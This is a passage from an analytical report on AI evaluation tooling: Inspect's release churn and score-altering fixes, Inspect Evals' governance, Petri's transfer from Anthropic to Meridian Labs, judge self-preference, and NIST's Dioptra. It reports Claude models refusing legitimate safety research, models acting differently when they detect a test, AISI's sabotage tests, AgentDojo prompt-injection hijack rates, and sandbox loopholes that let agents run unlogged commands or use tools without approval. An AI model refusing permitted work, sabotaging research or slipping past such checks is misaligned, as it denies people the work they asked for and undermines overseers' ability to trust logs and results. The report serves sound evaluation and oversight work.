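Automated checks confirm that the repository is public, that the version exists and that no other evaluation has the same name. Anthropic's model Claude then reads the code to check that the evaluation appears able to run, that the description is accurate and that the code does nothing dangerous, such as stealing access keys. People also use the collection to test Claude, but here it reviews other people's code rather than marking its own answers. Maintainers can overrule its objections, including those about security.

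An evaluation can pass all these checks and still give wrong marks, for example by rejecting a correct answer written in a different form. Under the old rules, reviewers checked evaluations manually and had a reasonable chance of finding such faults. The maintainers still publish guidelines on validity and scoring, but authors don't have to follow them to get a listing. Inspect Evals' *Evaluation Checklist*, which covers matters such as crediting copied code, is now a tool for authors to review their own work. The maintainers plan to show users how well each evaluation meets their standards and may later set a minimum.

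The register saves the maintainers a lot of work because authors repair their own code. Users also install each listed evaluation separately, so a library update for one cannot break another, which deals with one of the complaints from 2025.

But much of the checking is still necessary, and users now have to do it. AISI can examine a scorer before a major test, but a ministry with two analysts may just trust the listing. If ten organisations use the same evaluation, all ten may repeat a check that one reviewer used to do for everyone. Users also depend on each author to keep the code online and working, because the register links to the code instead of storing a copy.

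Central control also had risks. Abbas and colleagues warned that a shared collection could become a single point of failure and spread its errors to everyone who used it. They also worried that researchers might all rely on the same tests and overlook abilities those tests did not measure. The register lets people offer a wider range of tests without waiting for the maintainers to choose them.

The old system also left gaps in the evidence behind published scores. Qin and Tong (2026), in *What Does an Evaluation License?*, took one fixed version of the collection and tried to reconstruct past results for 124 evaluations. They had enough evidence for only 14. For 47 others, the main obstacle was that the available evidence was not firmly tied to the published result. Another 35 lacked the results needed to compare models, and nine lacked records of how a model acting as judge had reached its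 decisions. The evaluations may still run properly, but rerunning one produces a new result and cannot confirm what happened in the original test.

The missing records matter because a ranking can depend on how researchers count. AgentDojo tests whether attackers can hijack an AI agent with instructions hidden in the material it reads. Under the published method, attacks succeeded 20.8% of the time against Google's Gemini 2.0 and 27.2% against OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. Qin and Tong applied another documented method to the same attacks and got 32.0% and 19.7%, reversing the order of the two models. Claude 3.5 did best under both methods. They considered the second method open to dispute. They could make the comparison only because the original outcomes were available. A register that required authors to supply such records would be more useful to a government than one that only confirmed that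 a scorer existed.

Limiting repairs to approved contributors also makes it harder for Arcadia to find staff through open contribution. Its main senior engineer volunteered for about six months before becoming a paid contractor. A newcomer like Duong would now need approval before sending a first pull request. Outsiders can still report faults, but they would learn more about the code by writing repairs, and the maintainers could better judge their work.

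### The handover to Generality Labs

Generality Labs builds tools for evaluating the risks of advanced AI and measures to reduce them. It was maintaining Inspect Evals by 25 September 2026, but may have taken over months earlier. The maintainers' explanation of the May change refers to a template that Generality Labs maintains for new evaluations, which suggests it was already involved by then. Jay Bailey wrote in an undated forum comment that Arcadia ran the collection under contract to AISI and was restructuring. Generality Labs may have grown out of Arcadia's team, but the project's public description does not cover how it was formed.

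The description also leaves out Generality Labs' funders, its board and any current contract with AISI. AISI may still be paying for maintenance, as it did when Arcadia was in charge, or private donors may now be paying a larger share. Some of the large, long-term funding that Hobbhahn and Nanda called for may have arrived, but the project's own account doesn't mention it.

AISI remains the listed author of the package, and the code is still in the British government's GitHub account. If Generality Labs ran out of money, AISI could presumably appoint another maintainer without renaming or moving the collection. The new team would still need time to learn more than 120 evaluations, many of them adapted from poor research code. It would also need funding for longer than the three months in Arcadia's September 2025 contract, or its engineers would have good reason to keep looking for other work.

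## Inspect's release record: how frequent changes affect users and results

Maintainers of Inspect Evals have to keep it working as Inspect, the framework it runs on, changes every few days. Some Inspect releases break older code, and others change a model's score even though the model and the questions are the same. Users can protect themselves, but only by spending money or running older, less secure software.

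### How often Inspect changes

UK AISI's list of Inspect releases starts with two early versions, followed by 0.3.2 on 21 April 2024. The list ends on 26 September 2026, and the changelog includes 16 more releases up to the end of October.

| Period | Releases | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| 21 April to 31 December 2024 | 53 | 4.8 days |
| 2025 | 101 | 3.6 days |
| 1 January to 31 October 2026 | 109 | 2.8 days |

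The list skips 23 version numbers, so the true totals may be slightly higher.

Many software projects number their releases by a convention called semantic versioning. Programmers raise the first number for changes that can break existing code, the second for new features and the third for bug fixes. A first number of zero means the software is still in early development and anything may change.

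Since April 2024, AISI has raised only the third part of Inspect's version number, and the download page labels Inspect a beta. Version 0.3.279, released on 12 October 2026, contained only what AISI called internal improvements. Version 0.3.281, released three days later, dropped support for older versions of Python. Users can't tell from the version number whether a release is a small repair or a breaking change, so they can't set an installer to accept small repairs but refuse breaking changes. Someone has to read the notes for each release, and the notes for 28 October alone list 18 bug fixes.

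Inspect Evals, the test collection, has a clearer policy. Its *Versioning and Changelog Policy* reserves the first part of the version number for breaking changes, such as removing an evaluation. But the collection is also still below 1.0, and the policy puts scorer repairs in the lowest category, even though they can change a model's result.

### Fourteen releases in October 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published 14 releases of Inspect in October, from 0.3.274 to 0.3.287. Four have a heading for breaking changes in the changelog, but that count understates the disruption. The release notes had no such headings until AISI changed their format in the middle of the month, and even after that, the list of bug fixes included one change to how sandboxes behave.

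Version 0.3.281 requires Python 3.11 and includes a fix that stops an agent from filling the host machine's disk. A laboratory using Python 3.10 could not get the fix without upgrading Python. It might not have known it was missing the fix, because Python's usual installer would have installed version 0.3.280 without reporting an error.

Another breaking change, on 21 October, made Inspect treat a dataset field named "checkpoint" as instructions for saving progress during a test. If the contents don't make sense as instructions, Inspect stops with an error, which makes the problem hard to miss. Testers who already used that name for something else must set Inspect to ignore the field.

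AISI also reversed a reorganisation of Inspect's code within eight days. It moved the basic data types into a new package on 6 October and removed the package on 14 October. The old way of accessing those types worked throughout, so the reversal affected only programmers who had already rewritten their code to use the new package.

The changes to sandboxes were deliberate security measures. Since 14 October, Docker sandboxes have by default blocked containers from writing to folders on the host machine. Since 28 October, Inspect has read files from Docker sandboxes with the container's ordinary permissions. It previously used a Docker function with greater privileges, which an agent could exploit by replacing a log with a link to a protected file.

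An evaluation that needs to read a protected file must now request administrator access. Some users may also lose terminal recordings, which Inspect can make when a person does a task for comparison with models. If the tester has specified a user account for that person, Inspect now skips the recording on sandbox add-ons that have not yet been updated, including the one for Kubernetes. It gives a warning, but a tester who misses it will have to ask the person to repeat the task.

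### Repairs that change scores

A fix to a scorer or to how Inspect calls a model can change a result without causing an error. The changelog for September and October includes at least seven such fixes.

| Release date | What changed | Likely effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| 2 September | A panel of models acting as judges needs a strict majority to award a mark | Up or down |
| 16 September | The multiple-choice scorer accepts answer letters in bold or mathematical formatting | Up for models that format answers this way |
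| 25 September | The F1 scorer counts repeated words | Up or down |
| 6 October | The exact-match and F1 scorers stop giving full marks when the target is empty | Down |
| 6 October | Hugging Face models tested at the same time each use their own settings | Up or down |
| 9 October | Inspect keeps text and images in the order the tester wrote them | Up or down |
| 31 October | Long answers from Gemini no longer stop at a limit on each request | Up for Gemini only |

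AISI labelled only the first of these as breaking.

The F1 scorer gives partial credit for the words that an answer shares with the target. It combines precision, the share of the answer's words that are in the target, with recall, the share of the target's words that are in the answer. The formula is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Suppose the target is "Bora Bora" and the model answers "Bora". If repeated words count once, precision and recall are both 1, so the score is 1. If they count separately, recall is 0.5 and the score falls to 0.67.

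The change to judging panels can alter how many questions count toward the score. Suppose two models judge 100 answers. They agree that 60 are right and 30 are wrong, and they disagree about 10. Under the old rule, the judge listed first decided those 10, so if it had approved them all, the score would have been 70%. Inspect now leaves them out, so the score is 60 out of 90, or 67%.

Older versions of Inspect had a more serious problem with Hugging Face models. If a tester sent requests to two models at the same time, Inspect could use the first model to answer both. The log could then attribute the first model's answers to the second, and even a careful check of the scorer would not reveal the mistake.

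The 9 October change affected evaluations with images. Until then, several of Inspect's standard steps that rewrite a question's text had also moved it after any images, so a question written to come before a chart appeared after the chart when it reached the model. AISI warned that "baselines may shift on rerun".

The Gemini repair could change how models rank. Before 31 October, long Gemini answers could stop at a limit that did not cut off other companies' models in the same way. This would have put Gemini at a disadvantage on questions that need long answers. The fault was in the code for one company's models, so a reviewer who checked only the questions and the scorer would not have found it. This is also why it matters whether a company's own employees write such changes.

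### Why a three-point fault matters

Until the repair for empty targets on 6 October, a small fault in the two scorers could produce misleading results. The scorers simplify text before comparing it, for example by removing punctuation. If the target was only a punctuation mark, this left it empty, and the scorers gave the model full marks.

Suppose an evaluation has 200 questions, and six have targets like this. The model answers 120 of the other 194 correctly. The old scorer also counts all six answers as correct, so the model gets 126 out of 200, or 63%. If the repaired scorer marks all six wrong, the model gets 120, or 60%.

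The standard error of the new score is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200), or about 3.5 percentage points. Inspect Evals' *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* advises users to treat differences within about twice the standard error as noise. Here that means anything up to about seven points, so a tester who followed this advice would ignore the three-point fall.

But the standard error measures how much a score might vary if the tester had drawn different questions. The questions and answers here are the same, so the scorer caused the whole difference. Repeating or lengthening the test would not remove it. With 20,000 questions and the same share of empty targets, the standard error would fall to about 0.35 points, but the fault would still add three points.

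If a tester ran two models before the repair, both would probably gain about the same number of marks, so the gap between them would stay about the same. But if the older model was tested before the repair and the newer one after it, the newer model would be at a three-point disadvantage, which could hide a real improvement. If a ministry had decided to restrict any model that scored above 62%, the scorer version would determine whether the model in this example was restricted.

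Testers can check the effect of a scorer fault without paying to run the model again, because Inspect can apply a new scorer to the answers in an old log. The picture-order and Gemini faults affected what the model wrote, so testers have to pay for a new run.

### Faults that arrive through other people's libraries

AISI's release notes can't warn users about every change to the outside libraries that evaluations use. Some evaluations stopped working when a Hugging Face library moved to version 4.0.0, as Arcadia Impact told donors in 2025. Other updates changed how evaluations behaved without anyone noticing.

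The "datasets" library downloads and prepares collections of data. Some datasets came with a loading script, a small Python program that put the data into a usable form. These scripts are a security risk because they run a stranger's code on the user's computer. Version 4.0.0 stopped supporting them, so it cannot load any dataset that still relies on one.

One of these was GAIA, a test for AI assistants whose questions come with attached files. In *Datasets 4.0.0 RuntimeError*, NelsonGc reported the fault and asked for a version without the script. A maintainer replied that they had no time to make one but would welcome a pull request. Another user converted the data and submitted it. Programmers who used GAIA had to wait for a volunteer to fix the fault, even though the questions and their own code had not changed.

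Users could also go back to an older version of the "datasets" library. A reply in *Dataset scripts are no longer supported*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum, recommended installing a version below 4.0.0 and said some users might have to downgrade a second library too. This no longer works for anyone who wants the newest tests, because the November 2026 release of Inspect Evals requires version 4.8.5 or later, according to UK AISI.

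### Pinning in practice

Some users seem to pin Inspect to a particular version. Pepy, a site that counts downloads of Python packages, lists each version's share of downloads over one quarter of 2026. Version 0.3.207, released in April, had the most, with 1.5 million, or 6.2% of the total. A release from August came second with 4.1%, and one from February had 1.2%. Automated systems may install the same version thousands of times, so these figures don't measure how many people use each version. But an old version would be unlikely to lead if everyone updated promptly.

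Pinning one package is not enough to reproduce a result. The November release of Inspect Evals requires Inspect 0.3.285 or later, so someone who installs that release next year will get the newest version of Inspect at that time unless they pin Inspect too. They also need to pin other libraries that could affect the result, such as "datasets".

A user who pins Inspect to one version may be unable to update its add-ons. In December 2025, Meridian Labs (2026) raised the minimum Inspect version for its coding-agent add-on three times, each time to a version released that same day. A laboratory that had pinned Inspect in November could not use any of these updates, one of which added support for giving agents extra skills.

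People can also depend on Inspect without choosing a version. Vitals, an evaluation package for the programming language R, uses Meridian's add-on to run coding agents. According to tidyverse (2026), the group that publishes it, vitals finds and installs the Python software automatically. An R user who wants to reproduce a result may first have to find out which version of Inspect was installed.

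### Version numbers for individual tests

Since February 2026, Inspect Evals has given each test its own version, made up of a number and a letter, such as 3-A. Under the rules in its *Task Versioning*, maintainers raise the number when a change could make new results incomparable with old ones, such as a corrected scorer or a reworded prompt. They move to the next letter when a change affects how users run the test, such as a new name for a setting. A user who sees 3-A become 3-B may have to edit a command but can keep the old scores, which are no longer safe to compare with new ones if the version becomes 4-A.

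MLE-Bench, which has AI agents enter machine-learning competitions, moved from version 3-A to 4-B within a week. On 19 February the maintainers released 3-A, which skipped a competition that was no longer available. On 26 February they released 4-B, which raised the time limit for each problem to six minutes and let users set the amount of memory and processing power. The number changed because more time can help a model, and the letter changed because of the new settings.

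An old version of a test may not exist as a separate download. Inspect Evals' *Running a Specific Version of an Evaluation Task* tells users to search the project's history for the change that introduced version 4-B and install the code from just before it. In the guide's example, GPT-4o won a medal in 32% of competitions under version 4-B and 18% under version 3-A. The guide attributes the lower scores to the shorter time limit. That is plausible, but the standard errors are eight to ten points, so the gap could also be due to chance.

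The system depends on programmers noticing when a change matters. Under the Inspect Evals contribution guide, they should raise the version if a change "could affect eval results", so a programmer who wrongly decides that it couldn't will leave the number unchanged.

A test's version number also doesn't cover the scorers and provider code that many tests use from Inspect, and careful programmers can't fix this by themselves. When AISI repaired the exact-match scorer, any test that used it could produce different scores although nobody had edited the test. The guide to running old versions says that results with the same version number are comparable, but that claim is too strong. Users should also compare the versions of Inspect, which the log records.

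### Running old models again

When a test's version number changes, a tester can compare models on the same version by rerunning the older models on the new version or running the new model on the old one. Inspect Evals gives illustrative figures for the share of valid entries to MLE-Bench. GPT-4o gets 90.9% on version 3 and GPT-5 gets 95.5% on version 4, a lead of 4.6 points. The lead is 3.5 points with both models on version 4 and 3.1 with both on version 3. The standard errors are between four and seven points, so none of these leads is clearly real.

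A tester with 20 earlier results has to pay to rerun all 20 models whenever the number changes, and even one run can be expensive if agents work for hours. Some old models are also no longer available. The UK AI Security Institute noted in September that DeepSeek had retired the name V4 Flash and now answers requests for it with V4.1 Flash. Rerunning the old test under the old name would score the wrong model.

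A tester who keeps the old test only has to run the new model, but also keeps the test's faults, including any in the scorer. If the tester also pins Inspect to the old version, that version may not support the new model. Updating Inspect fixes this but also brings in any changes to its scorers and provider code.

### A shared format for results

Testers could avoid some reruns if published scores included enough detail to show which ones are comparable. The EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers and organisations interested in evaluation, has designed a standard format for this. The work grew out of a workshop at the 2024 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, according to IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation*.

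*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes the format and a public database of results. Each record covers one run of one model. It must give the framework and its version, the model, the source of the result and the scores. It can also include settings such as temperature (how random the model's output is) and a separate file with each question and answer. The coalition has written converters for three frameworks, including Inspect, so testers don't have to fill in the records themselves.

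In the example with six empty targets, two such records would show that one score was produced before version 0.3.277 and the other after it. A reader could then look for a change in the scorer before deciding that the model had got worse.

Differences between frameworks can be much larger than three points. Researchers have reported scores of both 63.7 and 48.8 for Meta's LLaMA 65B on MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, because they used different frameworks. The database keeps both results and records the framework used for each.

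Batzner and colleagues also reran three models on 14 tests and compared the individual marks with those in official records. In one test, the two runs had used different questions because a change in the data-processing software had altered the order of the rows. In another, one model's answers in the official record were empty and had scored zero, while its new answers contained text. Neither cause would have been visible from the average scores alone.

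The format can't recover details that nobody wrote down. By May 2026 the database covered more than 22,000 models, but for about 99% of the runs there was no record of which service ran the model. Averaged across the database's 31 sources and formats, only 23% of results included the temperature. The coalition accepts incomplete records because stricter rules would have kept out most existing results. It estimates that reproducing the runs it has collected would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, not counting expensive agent tests, so even partial records are worth keeping.

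CAISI has adopted the format, according to Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026). Founders Pledge gave the coalition $63,000 for a public dashboard of results, so it has an interest in the format's success. Founders Pledge does not mention whether CAISI will publish results in the format or only use it internally. Publishing them would help more, because outsiders could then check whether a government's scores were comparable with a company's.

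*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), proposes reporting principles to help companies, governments and researchers interpret and compare one another's results.

### The case for releasing quickly

AISI could spare users much of this work by publishing four releases a year. But government testers, who may have only a week to examine a model before its release, would then often have to wait months to test new models properly. Between 2 September and 28 October 2026, Inspect added support for more than a dozen models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. Some models work without specific support, but others fail partway through a test. Until 31 October, Claude models that Inspect didn't recognise could return an error when an agent's tools changed during a test.

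Security fixes are also urgent. On 28 October AISI fixed a fault that let agents run commands without Inspect recording them properly, which made the logs unreliable. Once AISI publishes a fix, anyone can read how the fault worked, including an agent with internet access. A laboratory that doesn't update may then be at greater risk than before the fix.

Quick repairs can cause new problems, as they did with Inspect's approval system. In some tests, an agent inside a sandbox can ask to use tools that run outside it, subject to approval. On 2 September AISI closed a loophole that let agents use these tools without approval. The stricter check also blocked legitimate requests when an agent used a different name for a tool, so AISI loosened it on 17 September as a stopgap. AISI restored the strict check on 25 September and corrected it again on 15 October because it was blocking requests from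 the coding agent Antigravity. A laboratory that had pinned any of the four releases from 17 to 22 September would still have the looser check.

Some software projects deal with frequent changes by maintaining a stable version alongside the newest one. AISI could choose one release each quarter and add only security fixes to it for the next few months. A laboratory could then fix a security flaw without also accepting a new scorer or a different prompt order. Inspect currently has a single sequence of releases, so users get each security fix together with everything else that has changed since their last update. To maintain a stable version, the few people who write most of Inspect would have to find time to adapt and test many fixes twice.

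## Petri: a test tool built by an AI company and handed to a nonprofit

AI companies could supply some of the labour that Inspect's small team lacks, but they also have a stake in how their own models score. Anthropic built Petri, a testing tool that runs on Inspect, used it on its own models and released it publicly in October 2025. In May 2026 the company handed development to Meridian Labs so that others would see the results as neutral. By then AISI had also used Petri to test Anthropic's models.

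### How Petri runs a test

Petri (Parallel Exploration Tool for Risky Interactions) tests AI models for behaviour such as deception, flattery and cooperation with harmful requests. The tester chooses three models: an auditor, the model to be tested and a judge. The auditor stages a conversation with the tested model, and the judge scores the transcript.

Each conversation starts from a seed, a short written instruction to the auditor. One seed in Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* tests whether a model flatters a user who is having a manic episode. From the seed, the auditor invents the user, writes the tested model's standing instructions and keeps the conversation going for up to 30 turns. It also makes up the results of any tools the tested model uses, such as the contents of a file it asks to read. If the tested model refuses or suspects a test, the auditor can go back to an earlier point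 and try something else.

The judge then scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on up to 38 dimensions and cites the messages behind each score. A high score is bad on most dimensions, such as unprompted flattery, but good on a few, such as admirable behaviour.

An ordinary evaluation uses a fixed set of problems and a scorer. Petri replaces the problems with an auditor and the scorer with a judge. Both are language models, and they usually come from the same companies whose models people want to test.

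### AISI's tests of Claude

According to Anthropic, AISI tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a pre-release version of Petri. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger exercise with three Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-5. It tested whether a model working as a research assistant inside an AI company would sabotage safety research.

AISI's researchers found the original Petri often unrealistic, because the auditor invented suspiciously convenient tools and fake-looking results. They built their own version, which imitated Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, at work inside Anthropic. To copy it, they intercepted and studied the requests Claude Code sends. Sonnet 4.5 rated transcripts from AISI's version as less like a test than the original's 74% of the time.

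Sonnet 4.5 was also the auditor in every test, including tests of itself. AISI chose it because it had done best in early trials. No model had a confirmed case of sabotage. A grading model flagged some transcripts, but people read a subset of these and found only false alarms.

People can find sabotage that the grading model missed only by reading transcripts it didn't flag. If 2% of those transcripts contained sabotage, someone who read 50 of them, chosen at random, would have about a 64% chance of finding at least one case.

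UK AISI could read the full reasoning of Anthropic's models but not of GPT-5, so it had more evidence about Anthropic than about OpenAI. It describes its tests of the Claude models as part of an ongoing collaboration with Anthropic. Clues that a model is being tested can come from the task itself or from a clumsy simulation. Anthropic, in turn, adopted this distinction from AISI in *Petri 2.0* (2026) and tried to remove only the second kind of clue.

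### What Anthropic handed over

Anthropic compared the transfer to its donation of the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, to the Linux Foundation. Mitchell (2026) reported the transfer on 8 May in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*, but the code had already moved. Meridian Labs lists the migration from the old repository under version 3.0.2, which PyPI (2026) dates to 21 April. Meridian's repository also holds the older version 2.

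Meridian controls the name in practice, since it publishes the package and runs the website. Anthropic's announcement does not cover trademarks, and it leaves open whether Anthropic gave Meridian any money or staff. Meridian's own funding is also unclear.

Some of the same people remain involved. PyPI's April entries list an email address for Kai Fronsdal, the first author of the original Petri work, as the author contact. JJ Allaire's PyPI page lists Petri and two of its add-ons alongside Inspect and Inspect Evals. One person therefore has maintainer access to all of them, which makes these tools less separate than their different owners suggest.

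Meridian calls Petri a collaboration between itself and AISI's Red Team, a group that attacks models to find weaknesses, and credits Anthropic with the original work. In that description, Anthropic has no continuing role in running the project. It remains an important user, having included Petri in its assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and it can propose changes, as any outsider can.

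Meridian now decides which changes to Petri to accept, but the transfer left Anthropic's earlier choices in place. Petri 2.0 had 181 seeds and Meridian's version has more than 170, so Meridian probably inherited most of them.

### How a company could tilt the results

AI companies also contribute to Inspect, and their researchers worked on some of the tests in Inspect Evals. For example, OpenAI staff created MLE-Bench, and Meta staff helped create GAIA. Arcadia Impact disclosed in its funding appeal that one of Inspect Evals' engineers also contracted for Anthropic. That appeal and Anthropic's and Meridian's accounts of Petri don't describe any deliberately biased changes, but they weren't written to look for them.

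Provider code is the most technical way to influence a result. An employee could allow longer answers from their own company's models, or make the framework retry failed requests only for those models. A reviewer who compared the code for several companies could spot either change. Neglect is harder to catch, because a company's engineers can leave a fault that affects only a rival's models unfixed, and there is then no pull request to review. The limit that cut off long Gemini answers until October 2026 put Google at this kind of disadvantage, whatever its cause.

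Before version 3.0.5 of Petri, Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok could reject the definition of a tool that Petri gives its auditors. This fault could leave testers with fewer models to choose from if they wanted an auditor from outside Anthropic. Meridian fixed it in the spring of 2026.

A company could also influence which tests a tool includes. For example, model A might misbehave in 40% of tests about leaking documents and 10% of tests about flattery, while model B does the reverse. With 30 tests about leaks and 10 about flattery, A would misbehave 32.5% of the time and B 17.5%. With 10 about leaks and 30 about flattery, the figures would swap. Each test could be fair and pass review on its own, so a reviewer would have to examine the whole set. Anthropic acknowledges a version of this problem in Petri, warning that absolute scores depend on how many seeds could bring out a behaviour, a number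 it calls "largely arbitrary".

Scoring rules also leave room for judgement. In AISI's tests, two of the Claude models often refused to help with safety research that they considered inappropriate. These refusals wouldn't matter if the rule counted only sabotage, but they could lower a model's score a lot if it also penalised a research assistant for refusing legitimate work. A company that knew its models tended to refuse could argue on reasonable grounds for counting only sabotage. Public review would reveal the rule, but reviewers might not realise whom it helped unless they had seen results under both rules.

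Since version 3.0.6, if the judge refuses to score a transcript, Petri keeps the transcript and leaves the score blank. Previously, the refusal caused an error that stopped that test. The change is sensible, but it can shift an average. For example, if 90 transcripts score 2 and ten score 9 on a dimension where high scores are bad, the average is 2.7. If the judge refuses to score five of the ten worst transcripts and the tester averages the rest, the result improves to about 2.4. A reviewer can catch this by counting the blank scores, but not by reading the average.

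A company that writes a test can train its next model on similar problems before anyone else has seen them. Publishing the test removes that head start but lets every company train on it. Reviewers cannot detect either kind of training by reading the software's code, so a government needs to keep some tests private. AISI reduced this risk by writing its own sabotage scenarios instead of relying on Petri's built-in seeds.

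### Whether judges favour their own family

Users can easily see which model is the judge, but it is hard to assess that choice by reading code. Meridian's instructions include an example that uses Claude models as the auditor and judge to test an OpenAI model. An example for Petri Dish, an add-on, uses Claude Opus 4.6 as both the tested model and the judge, according to PyPI. Testers can choose other models, but many people start by copying an example. Both examples are in the documentation of packages now under Meridian, so a change of owner does not by itself make the judge neutral.

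Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, measured how much this might matter. They gave 620 medical questions from practising doctors to eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Chinese company Alibaba, which makes Qwen. Each model answered every question, then ranked all eight answers without being told which model had written each one. The researchers varied the order of the answers.

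A model may rank its own answer first because it really is the best. To allow for this, the researchers compared different judges' rankings of the same answer:

Bias = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the model's own judge

All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 places. A model that ranks its own answer third when the other judges rank it fifth on average has a bias of 2 places. The bias was 2.94 places for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.97 for Claude Opus 5. Telling the judges which model had written each answer reduced the average bias by only 0.09 places, so hiding the names does little to prevent this bias.

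Judges also ranked the two answers from their own model family an average of 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. Ansari and colleagues caution that this average includes each model's ranking of its own answer. But if judges had favoured only their own answers, including their rankings of the other model in the family should have cut the figure to about 0.6. The higher figure suggests that they favoured the other model's answer as well.

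*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) avoided the overlap by never showing a judge its own output. Across 9,312 judgments, judges from four families of older open-weight models gave their own family 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support than the other judges did. Text from their own family was also easier for the judges to predict, which may explain much of the preference.

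Neither study used transcripts like Petri's, and the evidence from safety tests is mixed. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety test, reports that Claude, Gemini and GPT judges were modestly more lenient towards models from their own families. In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) ran an alignment test much closer to Petri and found negligible bias when Claude judged Claude. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) reports that some models play down controversies about the companies that made them, but when models from seven companies acted as judges, none significantly favoured its own company.

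Testers therefore cannot assume that a judge is either biased or fair, and have to check it on the test they are running. For Petri 2.0, Anthropic had every transcript scored by three judges, one each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. A panel reduces any bias judges have towards their own company's models but does not remove it. If each judge takes 0.6 points off the bad-behaviour scores of its own company's models, the three-judge average for each of those models falls by 0.2 points. A model from xAI, which has no judge on the panel, gets no such reduction.

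### What companies know and what they stand to lose

It helps to let AI companies contribute, because they know their own interfaces best and faulty provider code can make a capable model fail. AISI had to study intercepted requests to imitate Claude Code, which Anthropic already understood. Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish* describes a newer approach that tests models inside the real Claude Code and its OpenAI and Google counterparts. Engineers at those companies are well placed to notice when a test misuses their software.

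A company can also lose customers if a faulty test makes its model look weak, so it has a reason to repair tests of useful abilities, such as mathematics. But a fault in a test for danger can make a model look safer than it is. The company then has less reason to report the fault and may even benefit from leaving it in place.

Anthropic has nevertheless made Petri's tests harder for its own models to recognise, since models may behave better when they know they are being tested. For version 2.0, it rewrote seeds and added a check that asks the auditor to revise unrealistic messages. Together, these changes reduced the rate at which Claude models recognised a test by a median of 47.3%. They also caused some models to overlook the opportunities to misbehave that the test was meant to offer.

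### Comparing the safeguards

Three safeguards could help when companies contribute: contributors could disclose their interests, outsiders could review the contributions, and the test could be compared with a second implementation, meaning the same kind of test built separately by another team.

| Possible influence | Disclosure | Outside review | Second implementation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider code | Shows which changes need a closer look | Can find special treatment but may miss neglected repairs | Can expose both through different scores |
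| Choice of tests | Shows who proposed each test | Works if reviewers examine the whole set | Works if the second team chooses its own tests |
| Scoring rules | Shows who wrote the rules | Works if reviewers compare marks with transcripts | Works if the second team writes its own rules |
| Judge model | Shows which company made the judge | Works if people also mark a sample | Works if it uses another company's judge |
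| Early knowledge | Depends on the company's honesty | Finds little | Works only with private tests |

Disclosure takes the least effort. Arcadia's statement about its engineer took one line. A project could ask for the same information with every pull request, and Inspect Evals could ask for it when approving contributors. But disclosure only helps reviewers see where to look, so it achieves little if nobody has time to look.

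Outside reviewers can judge whether a score makes sense, but they may agree with the score and disagree about the reasons for it. Petrova and Burden asked 50 people to help check their Claude judge on 50 transcripts. On a five-point scale, the judge's score was within one point of the average human score for 84% of the transcripts. But the judge and the human majority rarely identified the same faults, scoring 0.11 on a measure where 1 means full agreement. A government that restricts a model because of a particular fault would need people to confirm that fault, not just the overall score.

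The strongest check for technical faults is a second, independent implementation. Petrova and Burden built their own software for running and scoring tests, and their top three models included Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, the two that Anthropic had ranked highest with Petri. This agreement makes it less likely that a fault in Petri's software produced Anthropic's ranking. It is weaker evidence that the tests were neutral, because Petrova and Burden generated some of their scenarios with Petri and Bloom, another Anthropic tool, and used Claude as their main judge.

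Building and maintaining a second tool would also take engineers, whom these projects already struggle to fund. A cheaper partial check for Petri is to rescore stored transcripts with another company's judge. This would test the judge but not the auditor, so the tester would still need to repeat some conversations with a different auditor.

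## The United States: NIST's Dioptra and the use of another government's tool

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US federal agency for measurement and standards, owns Dioptra, an open-source platform for testing AI. But the part of NIST that tests the most advanced models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), runs its evaluations on Britain's Inspect. Dioptra does a different job, so CAISI could not simply switch to it if AISI stopped supporting Inspect.

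### What NIST built Dioptra to test

NIST's cybersecurity centre built Dioptra so that researchers could run traceable, repeatable experiments on AI models, according to NIST's *Why Dioptra*. The first experiments were about security. ChannelE2E's *NIST unveils new AI model risk testing tool* lists three kinds of attack whose effects Dioptra can measure. An evasion attack alters a model's input, for example with a sticker that makes it misread a stop sign. A poisoning attack corrupts the data a model learns from. In an oracle attack, an attacker queries a model many times and uses the replies to infer how it works or what data it learned from.

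Suppose a transport agency wants to know whether stickers can fool a model that reads road signs. It installs Dioptra on its own computers as a set of Docker containers. Some run the web interface and keep records, and others, called workers, do the computing. The agency then chooses plugins, which are pieces of Python code, to load the photographs, run the model, add the stickers and count the correct answers. A short text file specifies how the plugins connect. A worker runs the experiment, and Dioptra saves the result with a snapshot of everything used to produce it.

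If the model reads 95% of ordinary signs but only 60% of those with stickers, the agency can add a defence and rerun the experiment with nothing else changed. Booth, Glasbrenner and colleagues (2021) explain in *Securing AI Testbed (Dioptra) Documentation* that they made the design modular so that researchers could swap datasets, models, attacks and defences in this way.

Dioptra's ready-made workers use PyTorch and TensorFlow, two libraries for building and running models on one's own machines. That suits a road-sign model whose files the agency holds. AI companies keep their leading models on their own servers, so testers need provider code to reach them. A programmer could write that code as a Dioptra plugin, but would repeat work Inspect's maintainers have already done.

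### Who writes Dioptra and how active it is

NIST employees and contractors wrote Dioptra, according to *Dioptra*, NIST's download page for version 1.1.0. The page's requested citation, dated 2024, lists 15 people. Four of them were among the five people who wrote the 2021 documentation, so a large part of the original team was still involved three years later.

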